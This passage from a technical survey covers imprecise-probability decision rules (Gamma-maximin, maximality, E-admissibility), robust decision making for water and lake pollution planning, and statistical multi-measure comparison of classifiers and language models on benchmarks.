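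Dilation itself is easy to defend, because after hearing "agree", the person knows that the coin landed heads exactly if the event happened, and they know little about the event. Gamma-maximin's recommendation at that point is harder to defend. The person could decide in advance to bet whatever the answer is and keep to that decision. But unlike Sally, they would have to act against their own ranking at the time, since Gamma-maximin ranks refusing above a bet whose expected gain might be −0.3.

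Another defence is to change the credal set. *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2012) shows that Gamma-maximin gives consistent advice before and after information arrives if two conditions hold. The first is that every possible answer has a positive lowest probability. The second is that a plan's lowest expected value can be found in stages, by taking the lowest value after each answer and then the lowest average of those values. For the coin, this means allowing the probability of heads to be 0.1 after both answers. The bet's lowest expected gain would then be −0.3 from the start, so the person would refuse the bet and have no reason to avoid the information. However, the probability of heads would also range from 0.1 to 0.9 before any answer arrived, so the person would have to discard their knowledge that the coin is fair.

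A supporter of Gamma-maximin could also accept the result and say that people who know they will be very cautious later have good reason to avoid news that would trigger that caution. That explains the behaviour, but they would still bear a loss from a problem that their own rule creates.

Maximality and E-admissibility don't force anyone to avoid the information. Both rules permit either taking or refusing the bet after either answer. But someone following them might then refuse the bet whatever the answer, which is worse under every distribution than always taking it. Elga's bets raise the same problem, and the same policies for sequences can address it.

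### Seidenfeld's case against Gamma-maximin

Teddy Seidenfeld built a decision problem in which a Gamma-maximin chooser pays extra not to see a coin. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, use a version of it with a fair coin and an independent event whose probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. Leaving out a tiny bonus that they add to break ties, the person can

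- pay 0.4 and receive 0.4 for certain, for a gain of 0;
- pay 0.4 for a bet that pays 1 if heads and the event agree, or for one that pays 1 if they disagree, with an expected gain of 0.1 either way;
- pay 0.35 to see the coin first, then choose between 0.4 for certain, a bet that pays 1 if the event happens, and a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't.

After seeing the coin, the person faces the earlier choice between options f, g and h, and Gamma-maximin again selects the certain 0.4, whichever way the coin landed. Someone who foresees this values seeing the coin at 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05 and prefers to pay 0.4 for one of the earlier bets.

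But the person could have had the same bet for less, by paying 0.35 and then betting on the event after heads and against it after tails. This pays 1 if heads and the event both occur or if neither does, so its expected gain is 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15 under every distribution. By choosing step by step, the person pays an extra 0.05 to avoid seeing the coin. To use the rule consistently from the first decision onwards, they would have to make bets that the rule rejects when the time comes.

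Schervish and colleagues connect such failures to the independence condition from the representation theorems. Gamma-maximin ranks the certain 0.4 above each of the two bets but below a coin toss between them, as with plan 3 earlier. Independence rules out this pattern. E-admissibility does better here because a mixture of two options that are not E-admissible is never E-admissible.

In Seidenfeld's problem, E-admissibility rejects the certain 0.4 after the coin toss, just as it rejected option h. Under every E-admissible plan, the agent pays the lower charge and sees the coin. The case is therefore strong evidence against using Gamma-maximin step by step, but it doesn't count against sets of probabilities in general.

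The size of the effect depends on how much the person knows about the coin. *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) repeats the example with a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.5. The bets that don't reveal the coin then have a lowest expected gain of only 0.05, the same as seeing the coin and taking the certain 0.4, so the chooser would no longer pay extra to avoid seeing it.

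### Solving decision trees

Analysts draw sequential problems as *decision trees*. Squares mark choices, circles mark chance events, and each path ends in a value. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) gives the example of a walker who can buy a newspaper for its weather forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. A plan specifies what the walker will do in every situation they might reach. There are two plans without the newspaper and four with it, since the walker can respond to each of the two possible forecasts in two ways.

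One method is to list all the plans at the start, apply the chosen rule to them, and then follow one of the plans it allows. Another is to choose step by step, considering only the part of the tree that remains. Kikuti and colleagues prefer the second because the number of plans soon becomes too large to list. They use a form of *backward induction*, which starts with the last decisions:

1. At each last decision, list the available actions and delete those that the rule rejects.
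2. Move back to the decision before. If chance could lead from there to several later decisions, combine every plan that remains at one of them with every plan that remains at the others. Three later decisions with two plans each give eight combinations.
3. Apply the rule to the combined plans and delete those it rejects.
4. Repeat until only the first decision remains.

With maximality or E-admissibility, this gives the same list as applying the rule to all the plans at once, provided every chance event has positive probability under every distribution. If action X has a higher expected value than action Y under every distribution at some later point, replacing Y with X improves any plan that could reach that point, so deleting Y early removes no plan that the rule would keep. For E-admissibility, a plan that is best under some distribution must also continue in the best way under that distribution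 from each point it could reach.

*Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) proves this result and shows that the method fails for Gamma-maximin and interval dominance. To see why it fails for interval dominance, suppose that at a later decision X is worth 0.5 and Y is worth 0.4, so the rule deletes Y. If the chooser reaches that decision with probability 0.2, and otherwise gets something worth between 0.2 and 0.8, the plan with X is worth between 0.26 and 0.74 and the plan with Y between 0.24 and 0.72. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance keeps both plans when it compares them from the start.

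### Permitted steps can make a rejected plan

Even under maximality and E-admissibility, a person who chooses afresh at each step can end up following a plan that is not on the final list. Huntley and Troffaes explain that the rule permits every step of a listed plan, but permitted steps don't always combine into a listed plan. With the contractor's offers, for example, both rules permit the second swap when the town considers it alone, but no plan on the town's list includes it.

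Huntley and Troffaes give a similar case with three rewards and two value models. The chooser can take a reward worth 2 under both models or move on to a second choice between two other rewards. One is worth 3 under the first model and −3 under the second, and the other is worth 1 under both. At the second choice, both are E-admissible because each is best under one of the models. When all three rewards are compared at the start, however, the reward worth 1 is not E-admissible, because the reward worth 2 is better under both models.

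A rule is *subtree perfect* if it recommends the same choices in any part of a decision tree that the chooser might reach, whether or not that part belongs to a larger tree. Only rules that rank all options completely can have this property in every tree, and some of those rules, such as Gamma-maximin, still lack it. Even maximising expected utility can fail if some events have probability zero, because a bad choice at a point that has probability zero of being reached doesn't lower a plan's expected utility.

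Anyone who solves a decision tree with maximality or E-admissibility should therefore choose one plan from the final list and keep to it, unless their evidence or values change. A diagram of the permitted actions at each point isn't enough.

### What the computation costs

In an ordinary decision tree, the analyst can replace each solved part with a single number, its highest expected value. Kikuti and colleagues show that when the probabilities are imprecise, replacing each part with a range doesn't work for maximality or E-admissibility. In one of their examples, four plans have overlapping ranges, although two of them are worse than another plan under every distribution. A range doesn't record which distribution produces which value, so the analyst has to keep the full list of remaining plans.

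Each plan's expected value is also harder to calculate because it contains products of the probabilities along each path. If several of these probabilities are unknown, an ordinary linear program can't find the lowest or highest expected value. Kikuti and colleagues avoid this problem when the limits on the probabilities at each chance point don't depend on those at any other. They treat the probability of each complete combination of events as an unknown. A limit such as "B has a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 if A happens" then becomes a linear constraint, since the probability of A and B together must be at least 0.2 times and at most 0.4 times the probability of A.

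In their tests, the linear programs ran quickly with up to ten events, while the general method took minutes with only five and often failed to converge. But the number of unknowns can grow very fast. A tree with five levels of two-way chance points has 31 of them, and if each involves a different event, there are 2³¹ combinations (more than two billion). Kikuti and colleagues suggest a technique that works with only a small part of such a program at a time.

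Setting the limits separately can also make the rules eliminate fewer plans. Their version of Seidenfeld's problem has twelve plans. When the event has the same unknown probability throughout the tree, interval dominance leaves seven plans, maximality five and E-admissibility three. If each bet can have its own probability between 0.25 and 0.75, all three rules leave eleven. The event could then be unlikely when the person bets on it and likely when they bet against it, so the rules can no longer reject the certain 0.4 after the coin toss. An analyst who separates the limits only to make the programs linear may therefore lose most of the rules' power to eliminate plans.

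## How do planners compare policies on many objectives with simulation models?

Planners of real water systems usually start with a computer model of the rivers, reservoirs and demand, rather than five plans and a table of scores like the town's. They call an option a *policy*, a state a *scenario* and severe uncertainty *deep uncertainty*. Given a policy and a set of assumptions about the future, the model calculates a result on each objective. There may be millions of possible policies. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, use "deep uncertainty" for cases where decision makers can't settle on one probability distribution for each key parameter, one model or one objective.

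### Searching first and testing afterwards

Kasprzyk, Nataraj and colleagues (2013), in *Many objective robust decision making for complex environmental systems undergoing change*, extended an earlier method, robust decision making, in which analysts test a ready-made list of policies in many scenarios. Such a list is hard to write when objectives conflict, so they used a search program to produce it. Their method has six steps:

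1. Analysts build the simulation with the decision makers. They specify the objectives, what a policy can change, and a range for each uncertain parameter.
2. They fix every uncertain parameter at one value, which gives a *reference scenario*, and search for policies on the Pareto front. The search uses an *evolutionary algorithm*, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best policies found so far. It finds only an approximation to the front.
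3. They rerun each of these policies in many scenarios drawn from the ranges. Kasprzyk and colleagues recommend Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into equal slices and draws from every slice.
4. They score how robust each policy is on each objective, for instance by the share of scenarios in which it meets a minimum standard.
5. They look for the conditions that make policies fail, such as low rainfall combined with fast growth in demand. This step is known as *scenario discovery*.
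6. They show the decision makers the trade-offs and the conditions for failure. If no policy is acceptable, they revise the model, the objectives or the range of possible policies and start again.

The search in step 2 deliberately uses no weights. *Battling Arrow's Paradox to Discover Robust Water Management Alternatives* (2015) argues that when analysts merge objectives before a search, some of those objectives determine the design in ways nobody can predict.

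The approach's weak point is that it searches for plans in only one reference scenario. Suppose the town had searched using only state 1. Plan 1 supplies more water in that state than plans 2 and 3 and is just as good for the river, so the search would have dropped those two and returned plans 1, 4 and 5. Testing the returned plans in state 2 afterwards would have left out plan 2, which is excellent in that state, and plan 3, the only plan that supplies at least 0.5 in both states.

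### Building robustness into the search

Watson and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Incorporating deeply uncertain factors into the many objective search process*, proposed a *multi-scenario search*. After the first search, analysts pick further scenarios in which the policies did badly, repeat the search in each one and pool the results. The town would search again in state 2 and recover plan 2, but it would still miss plan 3, which is not on the front in either state alone.

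In *robust optimisation*, analysts run every candidate policy in a set of scenarios during the search, and the algorithm searches for the best robustness scores instead of the best results in one scenario. If the town scored each objective by its worst result, this search would return plans 3 and 4 and discard plans 1 and 2. Discarding both is questionable, because a coin toss between them beat plan 3 under every admissible pair. Analysts who put a robustness measure into the search therefore commit to it before anyone has seen which plans it rules out.

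### A lake that can tip

Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared the three methods on a standard test problem. A town releases pollution into a shallow lake. If Xₜ is the pollution in the lake in year t, then

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + aₜ + Yₜ + Xₜ^q/(1 + Xₜ^q) − bXₜ.

Here aₜ is the pollution the town releases, Yₜ is a random natural inflow, the fraction is pollution that the lake's sediment recycles into the water, and bXₜ is the pollution that flows out. At the reference values, b = 0.42 and q = 2, recycling exceeds outflow once X passes about 0.54. Beyond that critical level, pollution keeps rising towards a much higher level even if the town stops releasing any, and only active clean-up can restore the lake.

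The town has four objectives, and Bartholomew and Kwakkel set a threshold for each:

- **Peak pollution** should stay below the critical level.
- **Reliability**, the share of years below the critical level, should be at least 0.8.
- **Utility**, the discounted benefit that farms and industry get from polluting, should be at least 0.75.
- **Inertia**, the share of years in which the release changes by less than 0.01, should be at least 0.99.

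Five parameters are uncertain:

| Parameter | Range | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Outflow rate, b | 0.1 to 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Recycling exponent, q | 2 to 4.5 | 2 |
| Mean natural inflow | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation of natural inflow | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| Discount factor | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.98 |

The reference scenario has nearly the highest outflow rate in the range. At the low end, with b = 0.1 and q = 2, the critical level is only about 0.1, and outflow never exceeds recycling by more than about 0.0025 a year. Natural inflow averages at least 0.01, so the lake tips even if the town releases nothing, and no policy can meet the pollution threshold in every scenario.

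Bartholomew and Kwakkel tried three types of policy: a fixed schedule of releases, a rule that sets the release every year according to the state of the lake, and a rule that does so once every ten years for the decade ahead. The one-scenario search used the reference scenario, and the multi-scenario search added four difficult scenarios for each policy type. Robust optimisation used 50 sampled scenarios. They then reran every policy in the same 10,000 scenarios and recorded the share in which it met each threshold.

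### Robustness, performance and computing cost

The table gives three results for each method. The *hypervolume* measures how much of the space of four robustness scores a set of policies covers, so a larger number means better trade-offs. To build the *combined front*, Bartholomew and Kwakkel pooled the policies from all three methods and removed any that another policy beat on robustness. The last three rows count model evaluations for a single run of each method.

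| Result and method | Fixed schedule | Rule every ten years | Rule every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, one scenario | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.153 |
| Hypervolume, multi-scenario | 0.064 | 0.142 | 0.216 |
| Hypervolume, robust optimisation | 0.058 | 0.122 | 0.190 |
| On combined front, one scenario | 1 of 90 | 2 of 48 | 6 of 110 |
| On combined front, multi-scenario | 25 of 291 | 26 of 113 | 58 of 209 |
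| On combined front, robust optimisation | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 22 of 22 |
| Evaluations, one scenario | 500,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Evaluations, multi-scenario | 2,500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Evaluations, robust optimisation | 15,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

Almost none of the policies from the one-scenario search remain after the comparison. Robust optimisation finds few policies, but all of them remain. The multi-scenario search has the largest hypervolume throughout, partly because it produces many more policies. Yearly rules are the most robust type under every method. For the ten-year rule, the multi-scenario policies protect the lake better, but the policies from robust optimisation do better on utility. Bartholomew and Kwakkel suspect this is because the 50 sampled scenarios happened to favour heavier pollution.

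A robust policy usually performs worse in any particular scenario than one optimised for that scenario, a loss that planners call the *price of robustness*. In the reference scenario, fixed schedules had a hypervolume on the original objectives of 0.283 with the one-scenario search, 0.268 with the multi-scenario search and only 0.053 with robust optimisation. The figures for yearly rules were 0.361, 0.325 and 0.237. There were exceptions, including one difficult scenario in which robust optimisation produced the best fixed schedules. Bartholomew and Kwakkel found no clear sign that adaptive rules lower the price of robustness.

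Each comparison favours the method that had optimised for the measure being used. Robust optimisation searched for policies that stay above the thresholds in a high share of scenarios, and the robustness test scored policies by that same share. The performance lost by choosing robust policies was measured in the five scenarios that the multi-scenario search had used. It would be fairer to measure this loss in scenarios that none of the methods had used.

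Bartholomew and Kwakkel generally recommend the multi-scenario search, and robust optimisation only for fixed policies when robustness clearly matters most. The difference in computing time supports this recommendation, since a realistic water model can take far longer to run than one equation. But they point out that every policy in the lake problem fails under roughly the same conditions. Scenarios that are hard for the first set of policies are therefore hard for all policies, which makes those scenarios good ones to search in. In other systems, a policy designed for the scenarios that were hard for the first set might fail under quite different conditions.

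### Changing the measure of robustness

Besides the share of scenarios above a threshold, analysts score policies by their worst result in any scenario or by their largest regret, which applies the minimax regret rule to individual scenarios. The town's supply scores alone show how these measures differ.

| Plan | Worst supply | Largest regret | Share of states with at least 0.4 | Share of states with at least 0.6 |
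|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 moves plan 3 from first place to joint last. The share also doesn't reflect how far a plan is from the threshold, so it doesn't distinguish plan 5 from plan 1.

In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) tested how often such choices matter in practice. They used ten measures to rank the policies in three cases: 72 ways of adding to the water supply of southern Adelaide, 19 rules for releasing water from Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood-protection plans for the Waas, a hypothetical river modelled on part of the Rhine delta. For each pair of measures, they counted how many pairs of policies both measures ranked in the same order. The table includes the average over all scenarios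 and the best case for comparison.

| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case and largest regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Largest regret and average | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

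Worst case and regret nearly always agree about flooding at Lake Como, but they agree on fewer than half of the pairs of policies in Adelaide. McPhail and colleagues attribute this to scenarios so dry that many of the policies never meet demand in any year. These policies all score zero on the worst-case measure, but the other measures can still distinguish them. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from ties rather than reversed rankings. The lake problem could cause similar trouble because it includes scenarios in which every policy fails. Such scenarios have little effect on regret, since a policy has no regret when no other policy would have done better.

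The study by McPhail and colleagues doesn't report how the threshold share compares with the other measures. Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) compared two threshold measures with two regret measures in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* and found that the measure used could significantly affect which policy to choose. The two regret measures tended to agree with each other.

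McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the measure to the decision. A threshold suits a hard requirement, such as a city not running out of water, and regret suits planners who worry about paying for infrastructure they turn out not to need. The more severe the consequences of failure, the more weight extreme scenarios should get. This is sensible, but a water utility may have all these concerns at once, and people with different interests will rank them differently. *How should diverse stakeholder interests shape evaluations of complex water resources systems* describes this difficulty in a large water-transfer project in southern India.

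### Where probabilities and values come back in

None of these methods requires planners to specify a credal set or a value model, so they are easier to start using. But planners still make the same judgements when they set the sampled ranges and thresholds and make the final choice.

If analysts sample the ranges evenly and count every scenario equally, the share of scenarios above a threshold is the probability of meeting it, assuming that every value in each range is equally likely and the parameters are independent. As with the council's weights, the answer depends on the scale. When b is uniform between 0.1 and 0.45, about 71% of scenarios have an outflow rate above 0.2. An analyst could equally have sampled 1/b, which is roughly how many years pollution would stay in the lake without recycling. Sampling 1/b evenly over the equivalent range would put only about 36% of scenarios above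 the same rate.

The worst-case measure is the other extreme, because it allows every probability distribution over the sampled scenarios. A credal set would let planners use knowledge that falls between these extremes. If hydrologists could say only that an outflow rate above 0.2 is at least as likely as one below it, analysts could reweight the existing 10,000 runs and report the lowest and highest probability of success for each policy without rerunning the model.

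In the lake study, choosing the discount factor involves values, as does choosing the thresholds. At a factor of 0.93, a benefit in 50 years counts for about 3% as much as the same benefit today, while at 0.99 it counts for about 61%. How much the town should care about later benefits is at least partly a question of value, which no one could answer by measuring the lake. Sampling the factor alongside the outflow rate treats it like an unknown fact, so the utility score averages over value models, with all the difficulties that averaging brings.

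Decision makers still have to choose a policy after the search. The combined fronts in the lake study contain 33 fixed schedules, 34 ten-year rules and 86 yearly rules, and no policy on a front beats another of the same type on all four robustness scores. The decision makers must trade a safer lake against the income from polluting it, a judgement the search did not require. They may judge better after seeing the actual trade-offs, but a range of weights could help them shorten the list before they pick one policy from a chart.

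The choice is harder when the objectives belong to different people. *Reducing regional drought vulnerabilities and multi-city robustness conflicts* (2017) concerns the water utilities of Raleigh, Durham, Cary and Chapel Hill in North Carolina. Earlier analysis had found that making any one utility as robust as possible could strongly reduce the robustness of the others. Planners can see this conflict on a Pareto front, but they need some other way to decide how much one city should give up for another.

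Some climate-policy studies state more of these judgements openly. They use *integrated assessment models*, which link the economy to the climate. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reviews the methods and describes choosing by the worst case as often too conservative. It discusses a 2012 study by Iverson that minimised the largest regret across a range of climate sensitivities, estimates of climate damage, and weights on environmental and growth objectives. Iverson's calculation therefore included uncertainty about both facts and values, without a probability distribution for either.

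*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses probabilities to average over uncertain parameters within each model structure, but assigns none to the structures themselves because experts have no strong consensus about which is right. It then selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret across structures, which leads to faster emissions cuts. In the terms used for the town, this is minimax regret over a credal set with one corner point for each structure.

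## How can AI models be compared on several quality measures at once?

Planners run each policy through thousands of simulated scenarios. People who compare AI models do something similar with a *benchmark*, a fixed collection of tasks with a way of scoring the results. The models are the options, and the states are the data sets or prompts users might give them. The objectives are measures such as accuracy, cost, robustness to noisy data and ratings by human readers. A benchmark contains only a sample of the possible tasks, a problem the town didn't have.

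Researchers rarely treat comparing AI models on several quality measures as a single decision problem. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) surveyed papers on text generation. In 2024, 88.0% of the papers evaluated several measures one at a time, and only 7.6% compared systems on all the measures together, down from 10.2% in 2022. Only 28.0% used statistical inference to check whether their results would hold beyond the sample.

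### What an average score hides

Suppose two language models answer questions from two data sets. A program measures their accuracy, and a reader rates the writing from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Model | Accuracy, data set 1 | Rating, data set 1 | Accuracy, data set 2 | Rating, data set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 3 | 0.76 | 3 |
| B | 0.75 | 2 | 0.65 | 5 |

Model A has an average accuracy of 0.81 and an average writing rating of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and model B has 0.70 and 3.5. To get one score per model, an analyst has to convert the ratings to the same scale as accuracy. Dividing them by 5 and averaging the two measures gives A 0.705 and B 0.70, so A ranks first. If the ratings are instead rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, A gets 0.655 and B gets 0.663, which reverses the ranking. The ranking changes because one rating point counts as much as 0.2 of accuracy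 in the first calculation and 0.25 in the second, although both seem to give accuracy and writing equal weight.

Both calculations also treat the ratings as cardinal, as if going from 2 to 3 were as large an improvement as going from 4 to 5. If 2 means unusable and 3 means usable, a reader might value ratings of 2, 3 and 5 at 0.1, 0.6 and 1. A's writing would then average 0.6 and B's 0.55, so A would be ahead on both measures.

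Robust dominance leaves A and B unranked, because the value models that fit the scores include some that favour each.

### The GSD-front

Jansen and colleagues call robust dominance *generalised stochastic dominance* (GSD), and they call the set of undominated classifiers the *GSD-front*. They treat every data set in a given benchmark as equally likely.

A model can get onto the front fairly easily. When delta is zero, the model with the highest average on any cardinal measure is always on it, because one of the fitting value models puts nearly all the weight on that measure. Jansen and colleagues say their method is mainly for checking whether a new classifier could improve on the existing ones, not for finding the best one.

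A different sample of data sets could produce a different front. To make the front less sensitive to chance, Jansen and colleagues also drop a model if a rival comes within a tolerance, ε, of dominating it. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the sample's front converges to the true front as the number of data sets grows. But ε has to shrink slowly, no faster than one over the fourth root of the number of data sets, so halving it takes at least 16 times as many data sets. Few benchmarks can grow that much.

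### Testing whether a rival dominates

Suppose an analyst wants to show that a rival doesn't dominate a certain model. The test statistic is the rival's smallest lead, meaning its lead in average value under the value model that is least favourable to it. A strongly negative number means that some fitting value model puts the other model well ahead. This could be luck, so the analyst runs a *permutation test*, which compares the real result with results from randomly shuffled data:

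1. Collect both models' results on the s data sets, and find the rival's smallest lead with a linear program.
2. Pool the 2s results and deal them at random into two groups of s.
3. Find the smallest lead of one group over the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times to see how low the lead falls when only chance separates the groups.
5. Reject the hypothesis that the rival dominates if its real lead is among the lowest 5% of the shuffled leads.

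For 16 data sets, there are about 601 million ways to deal the results, so analysts usually draw a random selection of them.

Shuffling the results this way ignores which data set each one came from. Both models' results on an easy data set can end up in the same group, so the leads calculated from the shuffled results vary more than they need to. Swapping the two models' results only within each data set would avoid this and probably detect more real differences.

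To show that a model is on the front, the analyst must reject, for each rival, the hypothesis that the rival dominates the model. Each test can use the 5% level without correction. If the model is not on the front, at least one rival dominates it, and the analyst can wrongly place the model on the front only by rejecting that true hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time. If some tests do not reject dominance, the analyst can divide the 5% by the number of rivals, repeat the tests at that stricter level, and keep only the rivals for which they reject dominance. The model is then on the front of the smaller group containing it and those rivals.

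Showing that one model dominates another is harder. In 2022, Jansen and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the first classifier's smallest lead over the second was unusually high. But rejecting their hypothesis that the second classifier dominates the first does not show that the first dominates, because the two may be unranked. They acknowledge that they would have preferred to test the hypothesis that the first classifier does not dominate the second, but found this too difficult to analyse.

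### Allowing for a poor sample

The permutation test assumes that the data sets are independent draws from the population the analyst wants to study. Benchmark designers seldom choose data sets this way, so Jansen and colleagues allow up to k of the s data sets to come from any distribution, without specifying which ones. A share of 1 − k/s of the true distribution then matches the observed results, and the rest could be anything. The distributions of this form make up a credal set, and the test has to succeed for all of them.

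1. Values run from 0 to 1, so the unknown part can raise or lower a lead by at most k/s.
2. If the rival's observed lead is d, its true lead could be as high as (1 − k/s)d + k/s.
3. A shuffled lead d′ could be as low as (1 − k/s)d′ − k/s.
4. The shuffled lead is therefore certain to be above the real one only if d′ − d is greater than 2k/(s − k).

At least 95% of the shuffled leads must clear this gap. The gap is about 0.19 if 7 of 80 data sets could be wrong, and rises to 1, the whole length of the value scale, if a third of them could be. The method can therefore protect against a few odd data sets, but not against a benchmark that leaves out most of what users do.

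### Experiments with classifiers

The first three experiments below are from before 2025 and compare classifiers, not language models. They show how the method works but don't measure how current AI models perform.

| Source of data | Sample | Compared | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI repository (2022) | 16 data sets | 8 classifiers | Accuracy and two other measures of prediction quality, all cardinal |
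| OpenML (2024) | 80 data sets | 7 classifiers | Accuracy (cardinal), training time and test time (ordinal) |
| PMLB (2024) | 62 data sets | 6 classifiers | Accuracy (cardinal), accuracy with noisy features and with noisy labels (ordinal) |
| WikiText and Wikinews (2025) | 50 prompts | Human text and 5 ways of generating text | One automatic score (cardinal), ratings by two readers (ordinal) |

In the UCI sample, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, dominated all seven other classifiers with delta at zero. When Jansen and colleagues ignored the cardinal information and treated the three measures as ordinal, they could rank only two pairs of classifiers.

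In the significance tests, however, only one of the 56 ordered pairs was significant with delta at zero, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. This is partly because a value model can assign nearly the same value to every result in the sample and put the large differences elsewhere on the scale. The smallest lead then can't rise above zero, however clearly one classifier dominates. A positive delta rules out such value models.

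Jansen and colleagues repeated the tests with delta at 0.00001, which left the order in the sample unchanged. They report eleven significant results across all the comparisons. All seven other classifiers beat a single decision tree, and gradient boosting also beat four others. This count looks too high. The Bonferroni correction, which they use elsewhere in the paper, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the *p-value* (the share of shuffled samples at least as extreme as the real one) must be below 0.0009. With 1,000 shuffled samples, a result meets that limit only if it is more extreme than all of them. Four of the eleven results did, all of them wins over the single decision tree. A simpler method, which requires a significant difference in average rank on every measure separately, found three of those four.

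The results were more encouraging in their simulations, which used seven invented classifiers with a known order and between 7 and 18 data sets. In all twelve settings, the dominance tests recovered the order at least as well as the simpler method did, and their advantage grew with the number of data sets.

On OpenML, the Pareto front contained all seven classifiers, while the GSD-front in the sample contained three. One of the three was a single decision tree, which strictly dominated four other classifiers, including the gradient boosting program xGBoost. The single tree had come last in the UCI experiment.

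A decision tree is fast, and only the OpenML experiment measured time. But speed can't fully explain the change, because the tree can dominate xGBoost only if its average accuracy in the sample is at least as high. The data may be part of the explanation. OpenML lets users upload results from models with varying settings, and Jansen and colleagues warn that this makes the sample less representative. If some users ran xGBoost with poor settings, the tree could dominate those runs without being the better algorithm.

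Jansen and colleagues then tested the support vector machine, an older type of classifier. At the stricter level, they rejected dominance by four of its six rivals, which puts it on the front of the group made up of itself and those four. This result would hold even if about 7 of the 80 data sets were unrepresentative. But the decision tree, which was not one of the four, dominates the support vector machine in the sample, so a report that a model is "significantly on the front" has to name the rivals it was compared with.

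The PMLB experiment compared a new classifier with five established ones on *robust accuracy*, meaning accuracy that survives errors in the data. Three measures together represented it: accuracy on the original data, accuracy after randomly altering 20% of the features, and accuracy after randomly altering 20% of the class labels. The tests couldn't reject dominance by any of the five rivals, so they didn't establish that the new classifier belongs on the front. This doesn't show that a rival dominates it, since 62 data sets may be too few to tell.

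### Human and machine text

Garces Arias and colleagues applied the method to a language model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. They took 50 prompts from encyclopaedia and news texts and collected six continuations of each. A person had written one, and the model produced the other five using different *decoding strategies*, which are rules for picking each next word from the model's probabilities. Two of the researchers rated the 300 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from. The team treated each rater's scores as a separate ordinal measure, so they didn't have to average them.

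The third measure was Q\*Text, an automatic score that combines how predictable, varied and coherent a text is. For each of the five strategies, the tests rejected the hypothesis that it dominates the human text, so the human text is on the front at a statistically significant level. This result holds only if at most one of the 50 prompts is unrepresentative.

Human text stays on the front if, for each strategy, at least one fitting value model ranks it above that strategy's text. This is a weaker result than showing that people write better than the model. Garces Arias and colleagues conclude only that none of the strategies has made human writing redundant. They also note that expert raters may judge texts differently from ordinary readers. They tested only one small model, so the result gives little evidence about today's strongest systems.

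Q\*Text also brings back the trade-offs that the method is meant to avoid, because its formula fixes how three qualities are weighed against each other to produce one number. The dominance test avoids weighing Q\*Text against the ratings, but its results still depend on the weighing inside Q\*Text. Using the three qualities as separate measures would have avoided this, though it might have left more pairs unranked.

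### Choices that remain

Apart from ties, adding a measure can add AI models to the front but can't remove any. Any value model that fitted the old scores still fits if it gives the new measure no weight, so an undominated AI model stays undominated. A developer can therefore get an AI model onto the front by adding a cardinal measure on which it has the highest average. For each measure, readers need a reason that doesn't depend on the results.

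The reason for using several measures also affects what it means when two models can't be ranked. Jansen and colleagues distinguish measures that approximate one quality, as in the PMLB experiment, from measures of different qualities, such as accuracy and speed. Better measurement might settle which model is more robust, but it can't settle a trade-off between accuracy and speed, because users may reasonably disagree about how much accuracy an extra second is worth.

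Robust dominance also assumes that a given score is equally good on every data set, which is doubtful for accuracy. A classifier that is right 75% of the time is useful if the data set has two equally common classes, but if 75% of the cases belong to one class, a program could do as well by always naming that class. Some older tests avoid such comparisons by ranking the classifiers within each data set, but average ranks can change when someone adds a third classifier. Jansen and colleagues think analysts can make the scores comparable beforehand, and they leave differences in difficulty between data sets to future work.

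### The case for a single ranking

When a front has several models on it, someone who needs only one still has to choose among them. Sometimes the exchange rate between the measures is known. For example, if a company loses $2 for every wrong answer and pays a known price per query, it can convert accuracy and cost into dollars and rank all the models. Jansen and colleagues agree that analysts should use a single criterion when it captures performance well enough.

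In other cases, a ranking has to combine measures or data sets that disagree. Jansen and colleagues argue against combining them, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of plausible conditions. For example, *pairwise majority* treats each measure on each data set as a voter and ranks one model above another if more voters favour it. This can produce a cycle, in which model A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

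*Beyond Arrow* (2026) identifies many realistic benchmarking situations in which pairwise majority gives a transitive ranking of all the models and has other desirable properties. This is a good reply to the worry that majority comparisons can form cycles. Pairwise majority also doesn't require converting ordinal ratings into numbers, and how it ranks two models doesn't depend on a third.

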